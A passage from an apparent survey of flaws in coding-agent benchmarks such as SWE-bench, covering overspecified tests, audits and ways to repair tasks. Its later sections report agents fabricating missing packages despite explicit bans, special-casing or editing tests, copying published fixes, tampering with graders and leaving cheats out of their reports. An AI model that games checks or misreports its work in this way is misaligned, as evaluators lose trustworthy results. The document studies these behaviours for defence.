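| all developers' tests | 877, from three agents | it fails a test that the reference fix passes | 68 (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff | the same 877 | it behaves differently from the reference fix | 260 (29.6%) |
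| PatchDiff with inspection | 77 of those 260 | researchers are sure that it is wrong | 22 (29%), with 51 undecided |
| UTBoost's added tests | 584, all from 26 tasks with known gaps | it fails an added test that two people reviewed | 92 (15.7%) |
| UTBoost's added tests, rerun | 11,041, from 30 agents | it fails an added test | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS | the same 11,041 | it fails an added test, after corrections by hand | 2,184 (19.8%) |

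*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies of this kind. It did not combine their results into a single rate, because the studies sampled different changes and defined errors differently.

The choice of sample alone can greatly change the measured rate. UTBoost's 15.7% applies only to tasks where the researchers had already found inadequate tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on accepted changes from all the tasks, the rate fell to 1.0%, though this second experiment also used newer agents, which may have avoided some of the earlier mistakes. The 29% from PatchDiff's manual inspection is a share of the changes that the tool had already flagged, so it corresponds to only about 11% of all accepted changes.

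The last two rows allow the fairest comparison because both sets of tests graded the same changes. SWE-ABS rejected about 20 times as many as UTBoost. We can't tell from the counts whether it found many more errors, wrongly rejected more correct changes, or both.

The number of wrong changes a study reports depends heavily on whether it counts a difference from the reference fix as an error. Wang and colleagues left the case of the reloaded Matplotlib figure undecided. If an added test required the canvas to be accessible after reloading, SWE-ABS would reject the same change and add it to its total, because a test can only pass or fail.

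Older research on program repair suggests that such differences should be investigated but shouldn't lead to automatic rejection. Wu and colleagues describe a study of Java bug fixes in which researchers used generated tests to compare 257 supposedly correct patches with the developers' versions. The tests found differences in 16 patches, of which 10 turned out to be wrong and 6 were false alarms. Some false alarms came from inputs that the program was never meant to handle, and others came from flaws or optimisations in the developers' fix.

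### When added tests copy the reference fix

The main objection to adding tests in this way is that they may turn accidental features of the reference fix into requirements, which would reduce false passes but increase false fails. This objection applies to all the tools described here, because they treat the reference fix as correct and use it to set the expected results of new tests.

In one example from SWE-ABS, pytest crashed when displaying binary data under a strict Python setting. The developers fixed this with a function that converts the data to safe, readable text, and limited the text to 42 characters. The issue didn't ask for any particular limit, and the function's usual limit is 240. But one of the tests SWE-ABS added required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, so a fix that used the usual limit could fail.

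SWE-ABS is supposed to catch such tests in step 2, when the model reviews its own work, or in step 7, when a correct mutant fails, but neither step caught this one. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 still had tests tied to the reference fix. They rewrote or removed those tests before calculating the main results.

The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, 53 out of 500 is the share of tasks with problematic tests. SWE-ABS didn't measure the actual false-negative rate, which is the share of correct changes that the tests reject. Without those 53 tasks, the tests still reject 1,683 of the 11,041 changes (15.2%). The known cases of copying therefore explain only a small part of the result, but the inspection may have missed others.

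The researchers read 100 rejected changes closely and sorted them by type of error. The results don't show whether the tests wrongly rejected any correct changes, because the researchers had no category for those. They labeled four of the 100 "other".

The check using correct mutants is also weaker than it appears. The model is instructed to write wrong mutants, so it produces correct ones only by mistake. In the paper's example, the correct mutant differs from the reference fix only in lacking a comment, so no sensible test could distinguish them. Exposing the 42-character test would require a correct fix with a different limit. The LLM judges agreed with human labels for 98 of 100 mutants, but mutants are usually close copies of the reference fix, while an agent may solve the problem in a completely different way.

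PROBE has more safeguards. Its tests may use only the program's public functions. It also rewrites the reference fix in ways that shouldn't change what the program does, such as renaming variables, turning `a < b` into `b > a` or replacing one kind of loop with another, and discards any test that fails on a rewritten version. Finally, an LLM looks for any remaining tests that check the developers' implementation instead of the required behaviour.

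The rewritten versions can expose a test that depends on how the code looks, but not one that depends on an arbitrary choice about what the program does, because they all share that choice. In the pytest example, they would all keep the 42-character limit, and only the final LLM check could catch the bad test. Correct fixes written independently by several developers would be a better safeguard, since some would probably use a different limit or none.

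## Correct changes that the tests reject

Developers' own tests also contain requirements like the 42-character limit, which a tool copied into the new pytest test. A developer writing a test already knows the names of the fix's functions and what they return. If the test depends on such a detail and the task description doesn't specify it, a coding agent has to guess. Such a test is overspecified and can reject a correct change, as one of the `split_bill` tests rejected change D.

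### How a correct change fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. One of pylint's programs draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user asked for these diagrams to show type hints, so that a parameter declared as `a: str = None` would appear as `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name:

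```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`. An agent could produce the right diagrams with a function of another name, or with no new function. The test file's import would then fail, and none of its tests would run. SWE-bench's filter for naming errors missed this task.

In other tasks, the tests cover work that isn't in the task description. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, then x = 0 is a solution, and an issue reported that the function missed it. The task description covers only this bug, but the developers' pull request resolved three issues, and one of its changes extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, so agents often fixed the reported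 bug correctly and still failed.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give more examples from SWE-bench Verified:

| Project | What the issue asked for | What a test required | A reasonable change that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django, date picker | no crash when a year, month or day is very large | the exact text `0-0-0` as the result | returns the values the user submitted |
| Django, login form | the username field on the web page should have a maximum length again | the limit stored as the number 255 | stores it as the text `'255'`, which gives the same web page |
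| Django, `add` filter | the filter should join ordinary text to text that Django produces only when needed | adding two such delayed *numbers* with `+` | repairs only the filter |
| pylint, data folder | data stored in `~/.local/share/pylint` | the folder for temporary cached data | uses the folder named in the issue |

The date picker already returned the submitted values for other invalid dates, so an agent that followed that behaviour would fail the tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that none of 15 submissions solved this task. In the last example, the test contradicts the issue, and none of the 30 highest-ranked submissions passed it.

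Hidden tests can be fair. *Relic* (2026) gives the useful rule that a benchmark may hide the inputs it will try but not the requirements. If a program has to read every valid JSON file, it is fair to test it on a JSON file that the agent has never seen. But a test that needs YAML is unfair if the task asks only for JSON and CSV.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to screen out overspecified tests when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026, it published a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. If any of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

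The engineers found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint diagram task. OpenAI calls these tests "narrow". In 18.8%, "wide" tests checked functions that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. A model may fail because a task is hard or because the tests reject good answers, so selecting failures picks out tasks with faulty tests as well as hard ones. If none of the 362 unaudited tasks had a serious problem, the rate for all 500 would be about 16%.

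Even a 16% share of faulty tasks matters when agents already solve most of the benchmark. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and many of the tasks still unsolved were probably among the faulty ones. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

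### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and reported many faults there too. SWE-Bench Pro should have had fewer problems of this kind, because its task descriptions include a list of requirements and an interface section, which can name new functions.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways:

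- **Agents supervised by a researcher.** Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell a gap in the instructions from a detail that nearby code would settle. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
- **Software engineers.** Five engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

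OpenAI summarised these results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, five months after making it.

The "broken" tasks in these figures include some with tests that were too weak or instructions that were misleading, so the figures aren't rates of false fails. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The figures also leave out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. However, the engineers may have been more inclined to find faults because they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged as suspicious.

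### Why a false fail is harder to prove

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Tests can violate either requirement without violating the other, but one violation is much easier to demonstrate.

A researcher can prove a false pass by finding just one requirement that the accepted change breaks. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method for auditing coding benchmarks, calls a test that shows this a "witness". For change C in the `split_bill` example, the witness is the test with 101 cents, which anyone can run.

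To prove a false fail, a researcher has to show that the rejected change meets all the requirements, including those a sensible developer would take for granted. No single test can establish this, and the failed test doesn't settle the question because its fairness is in doubt. Someone has to compare the change with an informal description and decide what the description implies.

*SpecGuard* (2026) tries to make this comparison formal. It translates the task description and the tests into precise statements and connects them, so that it can prove that they conflict. In runs with six models on SWE-bench tasks, it correctly detected a conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts (62%). It reached the wrong verdict in 153 attempts and couldn't fully connect the description to the tests in 602. A proof will also be about a different task if the formal version of an issue leaves out something that developers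 would expect.

### Finding overspecified tests from the text alone

Aggarwal and Hu tried to find overspecified tests without paying experts to read every task. They imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task description, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. If each of them writes a correct fix, would every fix pass? A model answers with a score from 1 to 4. Applied to the `split_bill` issue, which asked for shares that add up to the total and are as equal as possible, the scale would look like this:

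| Score | Meaning | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks what the description states | 100 cents among 3 people: the shares add up to 100 and differ by at most one cent |
| 2 | adds only what a careful reader would infer | the same check for 101 cents |
| 3 | accepts only one of several valid results | the shares must be 34, 33 and 33, in that order |
| 4 | checks how the developers wrote the fix | calls a new helper function that the issue doesn't mention |

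Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task from its description and tests, without seeing the project's code or the reference fix. They rate only the fail-to-pass tests. A task counts as overspecified only if both models give it a 3 or 4.

To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks already known to be overspecified or fair. They took the overspecified tasks from those that OpenAI's screeners had rejected in 2024 and from SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had repaired. The fair tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. The screeners had found no fault with their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved them, with code that varied between submissions.

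Aggarwal and Hu used 138 of these tasks to develop the judges' instructions and kept 206 for the final measurement. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%). Requiring both judges to agree reduced the number of fair tasks flagged, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of them.

The judges then scored every task in both benchmarks and flagged 117 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). All the judging, including the validation, cost $94.

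The judges flagged hard tasks more often than easy ones. On Verified, they flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's screeners had expected to take less than 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take over an hour. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, compared with 5% of those that nearly all had solved. Given this pattern, the 59% rate that OpenAI's audit found among tasks difficult for o3 is compatible with a rate of about 23% for the whole benchmark.

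The 23% and 35% are only estimates. The judges were validated on clear cases and may do worse on borderline ones. No SWE-Bench Pro tasks were known to be fair, so nobody knows how often the judges wrongly flag tasks from that benchmark. The judges also can't see the project's code, which might settle a detail that the issue leaves open.

A judge can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite an evaluation of LLM auditors in which counting every flag on a faulty task as a success overstated the auditors' detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. Their own 89% figure counts flags the same way, so it doesn't show how often the judges objected to the same requirement as the human reviewers.

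Other automated auditors look for a wider range of faults. PAIChecker, which Aggarwal and Hu also describe, found that 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had a mismatch between the pull request and the issue, as in the SymPy example. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes an agent that judges how clear a task is and how well its tests cover it. The agent can consult the reference fix, but labels a task underspecified if necessary information appears only in the developers' code or tests.

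### Relaxing the tests and grading again

If a flagged test really is too strict, loosening the disputed requirement should let some rejected changes pass. Aggarwal and Hu tried this with changes that agents had already submitted:

1. They collected failed changes from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They kept a change only if it failed at least one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests. This gave them 2,186 changes for 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.
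2. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to remove only the requirements that the issue left open. It saw the judges' reasons and the reference fix, but none of the agents' changes. It could also decline to edit a test that it considered fair.
3. The researchers checked that the original, unrepaired code still failed the relaxed tests, and that the reference fix and the previously accepted changes still passed.
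4. They ran the failed changes again.

The model relaxed the tests for 93 tasks and left the other 15 unchanged. Of the 2,186 changes that had failed, 1,331 (61%) then passed.

Loosening any test makes it easier to pass, so the researchers also needed a comparison. They took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and had the model loosen one requirement in each. Of the 417 changes that had failed the original tests for those tasks, 120 (29%) passed the loosened ones. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120. The researchers read some of the newly accepted changes for each of the five. In four of the tasks, the changes they read fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

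When Claude Opus 5.5 was free to decline to relax the tests and didn't see the judges' reasons, it left the tests for all 79 unflagged tasks unchanged but relaxed those for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks. Of the flagged tasks' changes that had previously failed, 49% then passed. This is better evidence that the two groups differ, although Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges and may have just repeated its earlier judgment.

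The 61% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these changes that were correct. In the task about pylint's data folder, all 30 top submissions failed the original test and passed the relaxed one. One of them used the folder named in the issue, so rejecting it was clearly a mistake. But the relaxed test accepts almost any full path that contains "pylint", except the old location and folders directly inside the user's home folder. A change that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, though nothing in the issue supports that location.

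The checks in step 3 can't detect this problem. They run the relaxed tests on unrepaired code and on changes that already passed, and a test that is too loose gives the right result on both. To detect it, the researchers would need to run the tests on partly wrong changes, such as the mutants that SWE-ABS and PROBE produce. They would then need to re-examine any relaxed test that accepted a mutant the original test had rejected.

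### Repairing the instructions instead

The other remedy is to add the missing requirement to the task description and leave the tests unchanged. Dan and colleagues did this for SWE-Bench Pro. One task in vuls, a security scanner, was to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name couldn't be read, agents followed the instructions and reported its folder name, `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the reference fix removes the `.app` ending. No agent had solved the task, but all five systems the researchers examined solved it once the instructions mentioned removing `.app`.

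Agents helped find these gaps, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing every reported fault. They required the instructions to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix achieves it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The researchers accepted the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

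This is a good check that the instructions contain enough information for at least one person to pass, and it doesn't rely on a model's opinion. But one successful solution doesn't show that every correct solution would pass, because the engineer may have happened to make the same choice as the original developers.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The main fault was an unstated requirement, which they found in 141 tasks (19%); they repaired 119 of these and discarded 22. In another 15 tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. Many of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks had sound instructions and tests but a faulty harness.

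Some of those harness faults also caused correct changes to fail. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct change had to update a sample settings file. The developers' test files included edits to the same file. The old harness couldn't combine the two sets of edits, so it couldn't add the hidden tests. This kind of conflict caused 44 failures for two models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The repaired harness restores the original file before adding the tests, and neither model has failed for this reason since.

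Earlier in 2026, another group had released its own revision, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the group gathered 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. Dan and colleagues note that the group relied on trial runs by models to confirm the repairs. Because the group started from reported problems, it could also easily have missed faults that nobody had reported.

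Adding requirements to a task's instructions can give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines the hints that benchmark builders take from reference fixes. If a test calls a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue or the project, the builders can supply the name, but the name may reveal how the developers designed their solution. For this reason, Dan and colleagues discarded a task if its tests checked how the reference fix was written. They also removed hints from some instructions. For the email program Tutanota, the original instructions specified which block of code to change, while the new ones describe only how errors should be reported.

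Dan and colleagues refused to loosen any test, arguing that this would change what the benchmark measures. Adding a sentence to the instructions also changes that, since the agent no longer has to work out the detail. If users would be equally happy with either result, as with the number 255 and the text `'255'`, the test is too strict and should accept both. If the result matters to users but the issue doesn't mention it, adding it to the instructions is safer.

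*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, includes repairs to tests that rejected correct changes and to tests that accepted incorrect ones. One task, in an Erlang project, was to make a program accept descriptions in a second text format. The original tests also required the program to convert descriptions from the old format into the new one, which wasn't part of the task. After the repair, three previously rejected changes by Claude Opus passed. The instructions for another task required removing every instance of a certain pattern. The original tests accepted an agent's change that left five instances, but the repaired tests reject it.

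### Should agents infer the missing details?

Issues written for human developers are often incomplete, and a good developer fills the gaps by reading nearby code. Many tests that seem unfair therefore arguably measure a useful skill. If every function in a project raises the same type of error for bad input, a new function should probably do the same, even if the issue doesn't mention it.

The audits already make some allowance for this. Aggarwal and Hu's score of 2 covers details that follow from an existing pattern, and OpenAI gave its investigating agents the project's code to look for such patterns. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* makes inference part of the task. It keeps its instructions deliberately brief and can check whether an agent follows important practices in the code that the instructions don't mention. Its validation agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution, so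 a solution doesn't have to use the names the developers chose.

*FeatureArc* (2026) supports the argument for the tasks in its benchmark, where agents extend a project through a series of stages, each with its own specification. It examined the first unmet requirement in 60 failed stages and found that all 60 had some basis in what the agent could read. Of these, 34 were stated outright in a current or earlier specification, 12 followed from the specifications, and 14 followed from the code that the agent had started with.

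Missing names were often the agent's fault in *FeatureArc* too. Hidden tests sometimes failed to compile because they used names that the agent's code lacked. Of these names, 44.1% appeared in the specification for the current stage and another 30.5% in the specification for an earlier one. An agent that omits a name from an earlier stage has not followed a specification it was given, so it should fail the test.

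Repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is unfair, either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had three models from different developers review each of its 4,404 specifications, and kept a specification only if all three agreed that a competent engineer could learn from it everything the hidden tests needed. The final set includes 575 that agents had never solved in blind attempts. However, both the writers and the reviewers of the specifications had seen the hidden tests, so a requirement may have seemed obvious to them only because they already knew it.

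The same argument is much weaker for the examples from SWE-bench Verified. An agent couldn't learn from reading more of pylint's code that it must create a function called `get_annotation`. In the date picker task, inference leads to the wrong answer. In the SymPy task, an agent would have to guess that the developers had decided to fix two other issues at the same time.

How often tests reject correct changes depends heavily on how the tasks were written. Nobody had to make SWE-bench's issues agree with its tests. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents write whole programs from scratch, writes the specification after the tests so that it covers every behaviour they check. It uses models to look for tests that depend on a choice the specification leaves open, and then studies how agents fail, because some gaps become visible only when a test rejects a reasonable program.

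Longer instructions don't always match the tests better. SWE-Bench Pro gives agents far more detail than SWE-bench Verified, yet Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged a larger share of its tasks. Its tasks require bigger changes, and the tests for a bigger change may depend on more of the developers' decisions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish the hidden requirements their tests assume and the results of any audits. Readers could then judge whether a failed agent had overlooked something in the code or had only chosen a name the tests didn't expect.

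## Agents that influence the check or already know the answer

Weak and overspecified tests give wrong results even when an agent works as the benchmark's builders intended. Even with good tests, a pass is good evidence of ability only if the agent could not influence the check and did not already have the answer.

An agent that interferes with the tests can cause a false pass. If an agent instead copies the developers' fix, its change is correct and should pass. But benchmarks use test results to measure the agent's ability, and a copied fix is poor evidence that the agent could have repaired the bug itself.

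An agent can also influence the check without cheating. Sion and April point out that if an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misreading of the specification can affect both, and the incorrect code then passes. The agent may also test only the cases it had in mind. In their experiment on three programs with 46 planted faults, a second agent with a fresh context detected more faults than the first agent's own tests did.

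### Set-up agents with an impossible task

A student report by Matter at Uppsala University examined what set-up agents do when they cannot succeed. Each of four small repositories needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a private server that required a password or one on a server that only a company's own network could reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute for the package or changed the tests, so Matter counted every passing run as a fabrication.

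SetupX, using the model Qwen3.5-Plus, fabricated the package in all 16 runs that had no rule against it. When a rule forbade substitutes and told the agent to report the problem instead, it still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. Some agents quoted the rule before breaking it. One noted that it wasn't allowed to write a substitute, then decided that doing so was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

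Matter then built a simpler agent and tried several remedies on two impossible repositories. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16 for each model, in which the agent fabricated the package.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| no rule | 16 | 16 |
| a tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| a general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| the policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
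| the policy with an explicit ban on substitutes, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| a direct ban in the instructions | 3 | 0 |
| a direct ban, and a tool that ends the run when the agent reports a problem | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool had no effect by itself, and neither model used it. An explicit ban on substitutes made the biggest difference. But with only that ban, Qwen never reported failure in the 13 runs without a fabrication, and kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. The tool that ended the run gave it a way to stop. None of the remedies prevented the agents from setting up a third repository whose packages were all available.

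These samples are small. An agent that fabricates in 10% of its runs has a 19% chance of not fabricating in any of 16 runs, and the difference between 3 and 0 for Qwen could be due to chance. Whether the remedy worked also depended on the surrounding software. In SetupX, it was enough to make reporting a problem a tool call like any other action, but in Repo2Run, Matter also had to replace instructions that stressed passing the tests.

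Writing a substitute can be legitimate, since developers use mocks in their own tests. Matter's count also includes substitutes whether or not the agent disclosed them. But a harness that treats passing tests as proof of a working environment would accept all these fabrications, even those the agent had disclosed.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had already used impossible tasks to study coding agents in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions forbade editing them and gave the description priority over the tests.

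In the `split_bill` example, the issue says that the shares must add up to the total. A "one-off" version of the task would change one expected result, so that splitting 100 cents among 3 people must give 34, 33 and 34, which add up to 101. A "conflicting" version would keep the correct test and add the wrong one, so the same call would have to give two different answers. No change that follows the issue can pass either version, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats, and nobody has to read its code or guess its intentions.

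In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a test's input and returned the output needed to pass. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents stop and ask a person for help cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

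*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every cheat was a special case for the altered test, and no model passed a conflicting task. The LiveCodeBench tasks already produced much less cheating than the SWE-bench tasks, and GPT-5's rate on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks was 2.9%. The newer models' rates therefore don't show that cheating on SWE-bench tasks has fallen since 2025.

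Adding one sentence to the instructions cut Sonnet's cheats on the same 60 tasks from 22 to 8 when the sentence said that an AI reviewer would read the session, and to 1 when it told the model not to write special cases for tests. When asked for a final report, the models described the special case in all 55 of the cheats Ghosh examined. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats.

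Agents also cheat on tasks they could solve honestly, so evaluators have to decide how to count those runs. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

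### Looking up the published fix

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so the developers' fixes are on the web, and an agent with internet access may find them. A project's Git history can also contain the fix if the benchmark's builders haven't removed the later commits.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's report from the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how often this happens. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Opus found it on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history, blocked internet access except for installing packages from approved sources, and ran the benchmarks again.

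| Benchmark | Model | Score with open access | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix for more than half of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 percentage points when it couldn't do so. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues similarly found that another model had copied fixes from GitHub for 351 solved tasks, but still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. The drop in score is therefore a better guide to how much retrieval inflates a result than how often an agent looks up fixes.

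The drop isn't an exact measure, because blocking the web also removes documentation that a developer could properly consult. Jain adds that agents searched for fixes more often when they were told to keep working without stopping. Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated an update in which SWE-bench removed later commits from the projects' histories. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

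Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, compared blocking the network with leaving it open and telling agents to work out their own solutions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 89.6% of tasks with open access and 76.9% under either remedy. For the other two models, scores under the two remedies were within about two points of each other. Such similar scores from two different remedies suggest that both removed most of the benefit of retrieval. But an instruction only works if the agent follows it, and the researchers say it can't replace technical restrictions.

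Blocking the network barely reduced attempts to find or reconstruct the fix. Three LLM judges detected attempts in 59% to 91% of runs, depending on the model. They also judged that hidden information had helped the agent in 24% to 34% of runs. Much of this help presumably came from the models' memory of their training data, since the researchers had removed later commits from the projects' histories.

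The same agents often looked for shortcuts on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, but rarely benefited. With the network open, they used a shortcut to solve 3% to 8% of its tasks, compared with 36% to 72% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### Recalling the fix from training

A model may have read a project's code, release notes and bug fixes during training. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its tasks or answers were in the training data. OpenAI also looked for contamination in the February 2026 audit that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified.

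OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the reference fix and used up to 15 turns to try to get the other model to reveal details of it. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the strongest examples. All three models reproduced parts of a fix or task description. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, named the file and function changed by one fix and quoted a code comment word for word.

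These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks or their fixes, but not how many, or how often a model uses such knowledge when nobody is trying to extract it. OpenAI gives one example from an ordinary run. The tests for a Django task require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that the model solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

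Contamination can help an agent pass an overspecified test, because an agent that has memorized the developers' fix can reproduce the name the test requires. Differences between agents' results on that test then partly reflect what was in their training data.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 80 of which require a name that the task doesn't state, and two agents can each write a correct fix for 70% of the tasks in both groups. Each agent solves 294 of the other 420 tasks and writes correct fixes for 56 of the 80. If the first agent never guesses a required name and the second remembers the name for half of those 56, the second passes 28 more tasks. The first scores 58.8% and the second 64.4%, although they are equally good at fixing bugs.

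Recall can also hide faulty tasks from benchmark maintainers, because a model that remembers the fix could solve a task whose instructions leave out something essential. This could affect one of the checks Dan and colleagues used for their revised SWE-Bench Pro. Each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one system, which they take as confirmation that every task is solvable. Their other check, in which an engineer who hasn't seen the reference fix writes a solution, is much less vulnerable to this problem.

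### Separating the agent from the grader

Many harnesses run the tests in the same environment where the agent worked, so anything the agent changed there can affect the result. A simple improvement is to test the agent's change in a fresh copy of the project, as SWE-bench does. When Dan and colleagues did this without network access, they caught several agents that had made fake versions of libraries they couldn't download. The agents' work passed in their own environment but failed in the fresh one, because the fake libraries weren't part of the submitted change. A fake library included in the change would also be present in the fresh copy, so the researchers also inspect the changes.

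Even in a fresh environment, the agent's code runs alongside the tests and may be able to alter the results they report. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, therefore built SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results:

1. When the agent stops, SplitBench collects the files it changed, but only from folders where the task allows changes.
2. It copies those files into a fresh environment that has no network access and doesn't contain the expected answers.
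3. A small program there runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs.
4. A grader outside that environment compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the verdict.

For `split_bill`, the environment would take 100 cents and 3 people as input and return three shares, which the grader would compare with 34, 33 and 33. A false message that all the tests had passed would not affect the grade, because the grader checks only the shares.

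Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, to SplitBench. The original graders and SplitBench agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 ordinary attempts. But of 429 deliberate attempts to tamper with the grading, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. It could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts that the model completed. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. For example, one task was to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. Its test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so the model wrote out every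 number below ten million.

Another five passes relied on public answers that the model had found online or remembered. Three came from code that produced the expected results without the required implementation, and one came from an error in the conversion. The test was narrower than a real attack because the researchers told the model not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls.

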